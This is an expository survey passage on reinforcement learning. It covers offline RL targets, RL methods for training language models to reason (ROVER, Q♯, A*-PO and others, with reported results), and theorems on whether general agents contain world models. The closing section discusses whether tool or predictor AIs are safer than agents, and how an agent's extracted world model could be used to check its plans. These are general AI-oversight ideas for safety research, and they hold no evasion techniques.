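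At each logged action, the paper's method, HQL, samples several alternatives from a model of the logged behaviour. It keeps following the log if the logged action's predicted value is at least as high as that of the best alternative, and otherwise bootstraps at that point. When the log contained mistakes, HQL had a lower error on the lock than both fixed targets at every length. On six groups of simulated robot tasks with horizons of 500 to 4,000 steps, it reached an average success rate of 74 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the best fixed target, which used 8 steps. These runs included a million steps of further interaction after training on the log.

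HQL rarely used long targets. It bootstrapped after one step in 77 per cent of cases and never followed the log for more than six steps, although the limit was 16. The same algorithm without the check, which extended every target, did worst on average, so the gain came from choosing which targets to extend. That choice relies on the predictor's own ranking, so if the predictor overrates a bad logged action, HQL will follow it.

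On eight manipulation tasks of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, a version of HQL that chooses 25 actions at a time averaged 82 per cent success. Fixed 100-step targets averaged 53 per cent and fixed 200-step targets 46 per cent, with the longer targets doing worse on seven of the eight tasks. Xu and colleagues ran each method only once per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

Recent papers also disagree about how far the horizon can be shortened. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes $n$-step targets as a common remedy for accumulated bias. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that shorter horizons can help in practice but argues that they can discard information that no algorithm can recover. For example, if training uses separate 50-step segments and ignores what follows each one, two actions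 whose consequences differ only after 60 steps look the same, however large the log is.

The lock experiments compare different amounts of bootstrapping but don't include complete returns. On the clean lock, a complete return would be exact, because nothing is random and the logged agent makes no mistakes after the first action. On the manipulation tasks, the decline from 100 to 200 steps suggests that complete returns from the same logs would do even worse. An agent that keeps acting can replace those logs with episodes of its own better play, which makes long returns less biased but just as noisy.

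## Does the reduction work for training language models to reason?

A language model may write thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before anyone can check its solution to a mathematics problem. If each token counts as an action, the horizon is as long as in the hardest robot tasks, and the model often chooses from more than 100,000 actions at each step. Choosing tokens at random would almost never produce a correct solution. But a language model has already learned from a lot of human text, and writing has a simple structure that avoids some of the difficulties of other environments.

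### Writing as a control problem

The history is the question and the tokens generated so far. The environment is deterministic because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. Every text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so the possible texts form a tree. At the end, a program compares the answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

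The standard algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which change the model's weights to make actions that did better than expected more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples $G$ answers to the same question and gives every token of answer $i$ the weight

$$\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If two of eight answers are right, the tokens in the right answers get a weight of 1.73 and those in the wrong ones get −0.58. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and compares the reward with that prediction. Both methods use expected returns only as a baseline to subtract from the reward, and neither picks the token with the highest predicted return. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) notes that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled answer.

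### What random typing reveals

In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, Haoran He and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of problem has a much simpler solution in principle, which is to act greedily on the Q-values of the uniform random policy. This is optimal in a finite tree with deterministic steps and a final reward that is either 0 or a fixed positive amount.

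With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a token's Q-value is the probability that choosing every later token at random produces a correct answer. This probability is positive if a correct answer can follow the token and zero otherwise. If a correct answer is still possible, at least one next token has a positive Q-value, so the token with the highest Q-value does too, and choosing it keeps a correct answer possible. The same holds at every later step, so the text ends in a correct answer.

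The greedy choice only needs to avoid dead ends, not identify the most promising token. This is why the reward must have only two possible values. In the three-step example, neither action is a dead end, but the greedy choice takes a certain 0.3 over an action that has a one-in-sixteen chance of earning 1 under random play. The argument also fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action earns the reward half of the time, whatever the agent does next, and another leads to four options, one of which always earns it. Under random play the first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.25, but only the second allows certain success. Haoran He and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may not hold when a model uses external tools or receives feedback along the way.

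The tree structure is less restrictive than it seems, because any deterministic environment is a tree to an agent that remembers its whole history. Such an agent never has the same history twice.

### Values too small to measure

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the only correct answer is 20 tokens long. After the correct first token, choosing the rest uniformly at random completes the answer with probability $100{,}000^{-19}$, or $10^{-95}$. If $10^{30}$ different continuations were correct, the probability would still be only $10^{-65}$. No feasible number of samples would contain a success, so the estimated reward for every first token would be zero. A trained predictor couldn't reliably identify the correct token either, because overestimating the reward for a wrong token by $10^{-60}$ would be enough to rank it first.

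Looking one step ahead is enough to rank the tokens, but with a single correct answer it requires so many episodes that Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon is about 20, the full length of the text. The theorem therefore removes the need for repeated policy improvement but does not make the search any easier, so a practical method has to find correct answers by some means other than random typing.

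### ROVER

Haoran He and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm called ROVER (Random Policy Valuation for Diverse Reasoning), which starts from a pretrained model. Each round has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and use it to sample several answers to each question.
2. Subtract the average reward for the question from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
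3. Express the Q-value of a token through the model's own probabilities, as
$$Q(h,a) = \rho\,\big[\ln \pi(a \mid h) - \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)\big].$$
4. Change the model's weights to bring each $Q(h,a)$ closer to the centred reward plus the average Q-value of all possible next tokens.

The average in step 4 follows the theorem because it comes from the random policy, which would pick every next token with equal probability. Most of the rest of the method departs from the theorem. A capable model generates the answers, and ROVER adds the reward at every token instead of once at the end. The Q-values are relative to a copy of the model that changes every round, so they all start each round at zero, and the model keeps the improvements from earlier rounds. ROVER therefore improves the policy repeatedly, which the theorem had made unnecessary.

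To keep several routes to a solution available, ROVER also samples tokens from a softmax, with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\rho}$, instead of always taking the best one. Haoran He and colleagues prove that this sampling loses little reward if the temperature $\rho$ is close to zero, but they use $\rho = 1$. With exact random-policy values, which lie between 0 and 1, the best token would then be at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as a dead end.

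ROVER's learned values presumably differed from those in the theorem, even on a toy problem with four letters, three steps and four rewarded sequences, each beginning with a different letter. Softmax sampling from the exact values at $\rho = 1$ would succeed only 14 per cent of the time, but Haoran He and colleagues report that ROVER found all four sequences and succeeded every time.

In practice, ROVER closely resembles the policy-gradient methods it is meant to replace. Haoran He and colleagues show that for small updates, it changes the weights almost as GRPO does, apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation and ROVER's average over next tokens. When they removed that average, the answers became shorter and less varied, and the model solved far fewer problems when given many attempts. Scaling it down to a fifth made little difference. The average probably helps by discouraging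 the model from becoming too certain, since it falls when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and the probabilities of all the others shrink. Its benefit would then have little to do with finding dead ends.

### How well ROVER performs

Haoran He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, for 600 steps on mathematics questions. They compared ROVER with the policy-gradient methods PPO, GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++. The tests included three sets of hard competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), three other mathematics tests and one set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of questions answered correctly at the first attempt.

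| Method | 4B, three hard tests | 4B, all seven | 8B, three hard tests | 8B, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8 | 20.3 | 7.0 | 28.8 |
| PPO | 8.5 | 32.9 | 10.9 | 38.2 |
| GRPO | 9.4 | 35.3 | 12.2 | 39.7 |
| DAPO | 9.6 | 34.8 | 13.2 | 41.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 8.5 | 33.5 | 14.4 | 40.6 |
| ROVER | 11.1 | 36.5 | 22.6 | 48.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 8.2 points is for the larger model on the three hard tests. The smaller model gained only 1.5 points over the best alternative. In a third experiment, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one, ROVER beat a model trained on the same questions by 0.4 to 0.9 points on four tests.

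The other headline figure is for pass@256, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 256 attempts is correct. On the three hard tests, the 8B model trained with ROVER scored 16.8 points higher than the best alternative. The models trained with the other methods improved little with more attempts and eventually did worse than the base model. ROVER's correct answers on AIME also used 17.6 per cent more strategies than the average for the other methods, when another language model grouped the answers by strategy. The 2026 conference version repeats both headline figures but puts the gain in diversity at 20.5 per cent.

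There appears to be no published independent replication. Sampling up to 256 answers per problem makes the test scores precise, but two training runs of the same method can still produce different models. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) measured this variation across 12 GRPO training runs of another 8B model, Llama 3.1. The average score over its tests was 21.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 20.0 to 22.2, which implies a standard deviation between runs of nearly 2 points. If ROVER's runs vary by a similar amount, chance could explain the gains on the two smaller models but would not easily explain the gain of 8.2 points.

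### Predicting returns under a pretrained model

A pretrained model produces correct answers far more often than random typing. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a few thousand samples are enough to learn which tokens make success more likely. The model's Q-values can still be misleading, as they can for any imperfect policy. But in a deterministic environment, the distribution of the model's returns contains enough information to calculate an optimal policy for a slightly different goal.

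That goal includes a penalty for departing from the pretrained model, which is called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R - \eta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the complete answer, $R$ its reward and $\eta$ the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The penalty helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{R/\eta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, every correct answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to the wrong ones. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts would then be right 96 per cent of the time.

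The model can't list all possible answers, so it has to apply this rule one token at a time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use a known formula for the optimal values in this penalised problem:

$$Q^*(h,a) = \eta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{R/\eta} \mid h, a\right].$$

The expectation is over the reference model's completions after token $a$. The optimal policy chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{Q^*(h,a)/\eta}$. For large $\eta$, $Q^*$ is close to the mean return, which is the ordinary Q-value of the reference model. As $\eta$ approaches zero, $Q^*$ approaches the highest return that the reference model has any chance of getting.

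Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The reference model's plain Q-values are therefore 0.1 for the left and 0.05 for the right, which favour the left. With $\eta = 0.1$, the values of $Q^*$ are 0.1 and 0.70, which favour the right. The same formula would solve the three-step example in one round of evaluating random play, since action 1 would be worth 0.72 instead of 0.0625.

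This works only because the environment is deterministic. If the reference model sometimes succeeds after a token, an agent can repeat the same choices and succeed every time. In a random environment, the formula has the same weakness as return conditioning. A gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 would have a $Q^*$ of 0.77 and rank above a certain reward of 0.5. The two approaches are closely related because, with right-or-wrong rewards and a small $\eta$, the optimal policy is almost exactly the reference model conditioned on success, as in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula.

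### Q♯ in practice

Q♯ leaves the reference model unchanged and trains a smaller model to predict the reference model's returns. To collect data, it writes the beginning of an answer with the current guided policy, switches to the reference model at a random point, and records the final reward. The predictor therefore trains on text that the guided policy writes, while its target, the reference model's success rate, never changes. As in SQIRL with one-step lookahead, each fit is ordinary supervised learning on complete returns. Zhou and colleagues found that performance stopped improving after two rounds.

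The table compares Q♯ with the unguided reference model and with controlled decoding, an earlier method that uses the reference model's plain Q-values. The predictor had 1 billion parameters. Scores are the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems for older pupils.

| Test and reference model | Reference model | Controlled decoding | Q♯ |
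|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

The same small predictor also raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model on MATH from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent. Q♯'s lead over controlled decoding is modest, perhaps because both methods rank tokens in the same order when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. They differ in how strongly they favour higher-ranked tokens. Q♯'s KL divergence from the reference model was between a third and a half of controlled decoding's.

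Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with other policy-training methods on a path-finding task, but did not compare it with PPO or GRPO on mathematics. In the path-finding task, several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write down the one that reaches a given goal. Pretraining teaches the model a shortcut: pick the first step at random and follow that path to its end. With five paths, this succeeds 20 per cent of the time. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, never did better than the shortcut, and the accuracy of DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, fell to zero. Q♯ and controlled decoding were both nearly perfect, so the advantage on this task came from training a separate return-predictor, not from the new formula.

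### Regression on the policy itself

Q♯ has to run a predictor alongside the language model for every token. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, avoid this by treating a complete answer as a single action. Its reward doesn't depend on any later behaviour, so the problem of labels that reflect a poor policy's later choices disappears. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives

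$$\eta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \eta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{R/\eta}\right].$$

The right side of the first equation is the optimal advantage, the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the optimal value of the question, $V^*$. The algorithm, A\*-PO, first estimates $V^*$ by sampling eight answers per question from the reference model. It then trains the language model by least squares to make the left side match the right, using one new answer per question at each step. If two of the eight answers are right and $\eta = 0.5$, the estimate of $V^*$ is about 0.48, so the target is 0.52 for a right answer and −0.48 for a wrong one. The regression produces the policy directly, so no argmax is needed.

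In their experiments, Brantley and colleagues departed from the formula by using $\eta = 0.5$ to estimate $V^*$ but 0.001 in the regression. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on competition mathematics. REBEL is an earlier method that also uses regression.

| Method | Training time (hours) | MATH500 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
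| PPO | 20.5 | 74.4 | 55.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 73.2 | 55.9 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 74.6 | 56.9 | 0.124 |
| A\*-PO | 11.0 | 76.2 | 56.3 | 0.078 |

A\*-PO's clearest gain is in computation. On longer answers, it took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO. Accuracy is similar across methods, although GRPO sampled only two answers per question, which gives it a noisy baseline. In the longer-answer runs, average accuracy on four competition tests was 21.6 per cent for A\*-PO, 21.5 for PPO and 21.0 for GRPO. With 32 attempts per problem, PPO solved 55.0 per cent and A\*-PO 50.8 per cent.

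Brantley and colleagues prove that A\*-PO can get close to the optimal policy using only a polynomial amount of data and no special exploration strategy. The main condition is that the reference model has at least some minimum probability of solving every question. They don't expect training to help with questions that the model practically never solves. In one experiment, they dropped every question for which all eight initial answers were wrong. This cut training time by 28 per cent, and accuracy was slightly higher. Researchers disagree about whether any such training adds new abilities, and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes its effect as sparse policy selection instead of capability learning.

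### Regression and policy gradients

When the answers come from the current model, A\*-PO's regression and a policy gradient lead to the same average update. Differentiating the squared error with respect to the model's weights, with the sampled answers held fixed, gives

$$-2\eta\,\left(R - V^*(x) - \eta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x).$$

Apart from the factor of $-2\eta$, this is the policy gradient for the penalised goal, with $V^*$ as the baseline. The sign is negative because training reduces the error but increases the reward. Since the baseline doesn't change the average update, replacing $V^*$ with another estimate mainly affects how noisy the updates are. A\*-PO's speed therefore comes from computing the baseline in advance instead of sampling extra answers or training a critic.

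When the answers come from an older model, an ordinary policy gradient needs correction factors, which become unreliable as that model and the current one diverge. The regression doesn't need them, because the optimal policy makes its error zero for every answer, whichever model wrote it. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in a method called OAPL. One copy of the model writes answers while another trains on them, and OAPL synchronises the copies only occasionally. The copy that writes the answers also serves as the reference model, so each synchronisation starts a new round of policy improvement.

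Ritter and colleagues report that OAPL beat GRPO with correction factors on three sets of competition problems. In programming, it matched or outperformed DeepCoder, a public model trained with a version of GRPO, using about a third as many sampled answers. Training remained stable even when the writing copy was 400 updates behind. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) attributes the success of such methods to implicit pessimism, meaning that they make good answers more likely without committing too strongly to the highest rewards in the sample. The paper's own variant was less sensitive than OAPL to the strength of the penalty and more stable with older data.

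Treating the answer as a single action makes credit assignment harder. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between simplicity and credit assignment in current methods, where methods such as GRPO are simpler because they don't train a critic. Q♯ instead predicts the return after every token, but its guarantee, unlike A\*-PO's, gets weaker as the vocabulary grows.

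## Where does the ability to make decisions reside?

A language model that solves a mathematics problem using Q♯ relies on a pretrained model, a return-predictor, a rule for choosing tokens, a way of collecting sample answers and a program that checks them. One could call any of these the source of its ability. One way to compare them is to replace one part, keep the rest and measure how the return changes.

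The original two-step example is small enough to do this exactly. L gives a reward of 1, and R leads to a choice between 3 and 0. An agent that accurately predicts the returns of its own greedy play earns 3.

| Part replaced | Replacement | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 |
| Predictor | gives every action the same value, so the agent breaks ties at random | 1.25 |
| Greedy choice | picks at random | 1.25 |
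| Data gathering | a log in which the agent always took the 0 after R | 1 |
| Reward during training | every reward has the opposite sign | 0 |

Every replacement lowers the return, so the agent needs all four parts. To find out what makes a good agent better than a bad one, we can instead swap parts between an expert and a beginner that both follow the recipe. Both use the same argmax to select actions, so swapping their selection rules changes nothing, but swapping their predictors turns the beginner into the expert. Similarly, AIQI always uses the same rule for choosing actions, and its behaviour becomes nearly optimal because its predictions improve.

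In this sense the competence is in the predictor, but the predictor's accuracy depends on the argmax. In the three-step example, a predictor that is accurate for a greedy agent gives action 1 a value of 1. If the agent chose randomly after the first step, the true value would be 1/16. Other selection rules can also lead to bad decisions even with a good predictor. In the gambling example, averaging over the predicted returns leads to the safe 5, while conditioning on a return of 10 leads to a gamble worth 1 on average.

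The reward is easier to replace in some agents than in others. Ellefsen and Torresen improved a Doom agent by changing only the weights of its goals. But Dosovitskiy and Koltun's agents adapted well to a new goal only if they had trained on varied goals. A new reward is useful only if the predictor has learned about consequences that the old reward didn't cover.

### Does a good agent need a world model?

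Kim and Lee conclude that an agent can become nearly optimal in general environments without an explicit world model. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its returns but never the next observation. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) appear to prove the opposite, arguing that there is no "model-free path to general agents".

A world model here is an estimate of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can fully observe the current one. The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of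 success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Someone who can only give this agent goals and watch its first action can work out $P$ by offering it two bets on the next ten times it takes the action in question. One bet is that the action leads to the given state at most $k$ times, and the other is that it does so more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the bets. If $P = 0.3$, the chance of at most two such outcomes is 38 per cent, so for $k = 2$ a competent agent bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is 65 per cent, so for $k = 3$ it switches to the other bet. The switch shows that $P$ is about 3/10.

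Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate $\hat P$ is bounded by

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.07. For an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, the method recovers $P$ to the same accuracy if the guarantee extends to a depth of 901. The method can fail for rare events. If $P$ is 0.001, the error bound at $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ is 0.005, five times $P$, so the agent may contain almost no information about the event.

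They also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step doesn't need to learn a world model. Its choices show at most which action is more likely to reach a state. The agent would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01.

The method was tested on imperfect agents trained on random experience in a generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. The extracted model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the depth at which the agent's average performance remained good.

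### Do the two results conflict?

The theorems are compatible because Kim and Lee describe what their agent computes, while Richens and colleagues describe what an observer could infer from an agent's choices. Those choices can reveal the transition probabilities even if no component of the agent predicts the next state.

The two papers also use the term "general agent" differently. AIQI pursues one reward function in an unknown environment from a very large class, while Richens and colleagues' agent pursues a very large class of goals in one environment. The second theorem doesn't apply to AIQI because AIQI doesn't take goals as input and its environment need not have visible, recurring states.

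One could build an environment that announces a new goal at the start of each task and rewards the agent for achieving it. AIQI would then have to pursue many goals, and its choices should reveal something about the transition probabilities. It is unclear how much they would reveal, because discounting makes long sequences of sub-goals nearly worthless, and a near-optimal agent may ignore differences smaller than its tolerance.

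With a single reward function, an agent's choices reveal much less about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that an optimal deterministic policy contains $n \log m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is 46 bits, but the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy leaves most of them undetermined.

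A return-predictor contains more information than the policy it produces, because it assigns a number to every action. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) examines when these numbers determine the environment. Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 0, 0.5 and 1. If its Q-value is 0.5, it may always lead to the middle state, or it may lead to each of the other two half the time. If the same states are worth 1, 0 and 1 for a second goal, the action's Q-value for that goal is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. In this example the two Q-values determine all three probabilities, since the probabilities must add up to 1.

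Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost any reward function, if the Q-values are exact. A maze with a single rewarded square is an exception, because squares at the same distance from the reward have the same value. Their theorem for finite random environments requires at least as many suitable goals as states. AIQI has only one reward function, but because it predicts the distribution of returns instead of the mean, it could distinguish a guaranteed return of 0.5 from an even chance of 0 or 1. It still couldn't identify the next state if the middle state itself led to an even chance of 0 or 1.

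They also extracted world models from trained agents, including one that controls a simulated arm in a task called Reacher. Four goals were enough to extract an accurate model, although the arm can take a continuous range of positions. They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching given angular velocities, even though the original agent had trained only on positions. The original predictor therefore contained information that the agent never used when it chose actions by argmax.

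*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that choose at random and don't see the full state. The failure rate $\delta$ must be below one half, since an agent that flips a coin between the two bets reveals nothing. The result covers even an environment in which every state looks the same, because the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent has to know the probabilities to choose the better bet. After that first choice, moving at random is optimal. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, the agent may not need to know the underlying world. This is closer to AIQI's situation, where the agent receives only observations and rewards.

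Part of the disagreement is over the term "world model". In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) says the term is loosely defined and covers predictors of an environment's dynamics, learned simulators, and models that generate observations and actions together. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) uses it for the critic of a PPO agent in Crafter, a survival game. The experiments changed one feature of a state at a time and recorded how the predicted return changed. This can show that the critic has learned what matters for reward, but it is weaker evidence of a world model than recovering transition probabilities, because any accurate return-predictor must respond correctly to such changes.

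Richens and colleagues conclude that model-free methods lose a key attraction because general agents can't avoid learning a world model. But their theorem doesn't show that learning an explicit model is as easy as learning to predict returns. In the experiments by Veness and colleagues, SkipCTS was accurate enough to predict returns in Pong but too inaccurate to plan with. Those agents had only one goal, so the result might differ for an agent with thousands of goals.

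### What does the base model contribute?

Kim and Lee's results already include a replacement test for data gathering, in which the predictor and argmax stay the same and only the source of the data changes. AIQI becomes nearly optimal when it learns from its own history but can fail forever when it learns from another policy's, because the predictor learns the returns of whichever policy produced the data.

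When a language model learns to reason, it writes the sample answers itself, so its earlier training largely determines what it explores. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyse this by counting the answers the learner generates, which they use to measure computation. They separately count the answers it submits for a score, since scoring can be expensive if a person has to judge them.

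As with Q♯, the goal is to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. Coverage is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the base model. If answers are either right or wrong and the penalty strength is 0.05, this ratio is about 1,000 for a base model that is right once in 1,000 attempts, and about a million for one that is right once in a million.

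A simple method that only scores samples from its current model may need about that many scores. Methods that deliberately seek informative answers can need far fewer, and the number they need doesn't depend on the ratio. But Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every algorithm in their framework must generate at least roughly as many answers as the ratio, even if it submits only a few for scoring. Replacing a good base model with a poor one can therefore increase the computation a thousandfold without increasing the number of scores.

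Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few scores, and its computation is polynomial in the ratio. It achieves this by using the base model to narrow the search while it generates answers. They also prove that no method can match both properties if it explores only with policies of the standard form, as methods that merely change the training objective do.

These results assume that a known list of features describes each answer and that a weighted sum of these features determines how much more or less likely the optimal policy makes that answer. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. The features would then come from pretraining, even if the base model rarely produces a correct answer, so the results don't mean that a learner with few scores could do without pretraining.

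Exploring one token at a time can relax the coverage requirement. Suppose a correct answer has 20 tokens, and the base model gives each correct token a probability of one half. The whole answer has a probability of about one in a million, but each token is easy to find. Under additional assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that the computation required can depend on coverage of individual tokens instead of the whole answer.

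*Where do you get your capabilities from?*, an online essay, attributes much of the base model's own ability to imitation of people, who learned what works by trying things. It argues more broadly that all capabilities ultimately come from searching for actions with good consequences, a category that includes evolution and reinforcement learning. A commenter objected that such a search uses models of the world but doesn't produce them. The author mostly agreed, but gave curiosity-driven learning as an exception. In this kind of learning, a program may train several predictors and search for situations in which they disagree, which provides data that improve the predictions.

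### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If the base model already produces correct answers, training may only make them more frequent. Yue and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for this view in 2025. As *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports, they found that base models match their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. Other researchers found that base models already backtrack and check their own work. On this view, training improves the model's first attempt but makes its answers less varied.

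For example, suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one in 5 per cent of attempts and the other in 1 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 100 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 3 to 50 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves an average of 96 per cent of the problems at least once, while the trained model still solves 50 per cent.

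*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view and cites studies in which training also raised the success rate over many attempts. It argues that training a model on sub-tasks it can already solve lets it build longer solutions that were previously absent. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it solves the long problem 35 per cent of the time.

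With 256 attempts, the base model would have a 0.15 per cent chance of solving this problem, while the trained model would almost certainly solve it, which looks like a new ability. With a million attempts, the base model's chance would rise to 99.7 per cent. Which side appears to be right therefore depends partly on the number of attempts. An ability that takes a million attempts to appear has little practical value unless something can recognise the one correct answer.

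The training method also affects how much of the base model's variety is lost. In experiments by Haoran He and colleagues, ROVER lost less than the policy-gradient methods did. A loss of variety under one algorithm is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning in general can do.

The title of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make". The paper compares explanations by intervening on the base model of just one trained model, using hard competition problems. If a few decisions account for most of the gain, both camps could be partly right. The base model could carry out nearly every step, and training would supply the choices that lead to a complete solution.

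### Is a predictor safer than an agent?

If one line of code turns a return-predictor into an agent, building only predictors may offer little protection. But Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for such systems in 2011 and later. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, quotes his argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* before disputing it.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then displays the answer and the reasons for it, while the agent carries out the action. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and leaves the driver free to ignore them. He saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive anyone, because it does not choose its answers to maximise their effect on the user. He also thought that a very capable tool could help researchers make more autonomous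 systems safe.

More recent proposals go further and leave out the choice of action. Richens and colleagues cite Bengio and colleagues (2025) and Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) for the idea of avoiding the inherent safety problems of agents by building passive oracles instead, which are essentially world models.

Such an oracle is further from being an agent than a return-predictor is. A return-predictor already has a reward built in and needs only one prediction per action. A model that predicts observations also needs a goal and a planning method, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon. But a general sequence model can be closer to an agent. Zhu describes how conditional prediction can combine a world model and a policy in one model. The Decision Transformer works this way, and its user only has to specify a high return. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could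 role-play agents, although it was trained only to predict text.

Gwern's main argument is that people will prefer agents even if tools are safer. If a person accounts for half the time it takes to make a decision, speeding up the program can never make the process more than twice as fast. In chess, people once improved on computers' moves by choosing among their suggestions, but from around 2007 the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games between human-computer teams. This argument is about what people will build, and it doesn't show that a tool is dangerous while it remains a tool.

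*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues that agents will make better predictions because they can choose which data to collect and how to use their computing time. The bandit results support the claim about data, since well-chosen exploration wastes less than random picks. Gwern adds that an agent can do anything a tool can by taking no actions except to communicate. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

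One reply is that a program can choose its data without having wide powers to act. Its developers can let it select which examples to label or which simulations to run, and still require a person's approval for anything else. Gwern counts choosing data as a form of agency, so the reply is consistent with much of his argument about learning and conflicts only with the step from choosing data to acting freely in the world.

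A tool's answers also affect the world when people follow them. Gwern notes that drivers who use navigation apps change the traffic the apps predict. A predictor trained once on an old log can't have influenced its own labels. But if its developers keep retraining it on the results of its advice, its users complete the recipe's loop of acting, collecting data and refitting. The users' approval provides some protection, but Gwern adds that an explanation can leave out an important drawback, and that people check less as they come to trust a system.

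Richens and colleagues suggest using the opposite conversion for safety. If a capable agent's choices encode a world model, its developers could extract that model and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent improved at long tasks, where Richens and colleagues expect the most serious problems. Their demonstration is limited to 20 states, and they leave methods for larger systems to future research.
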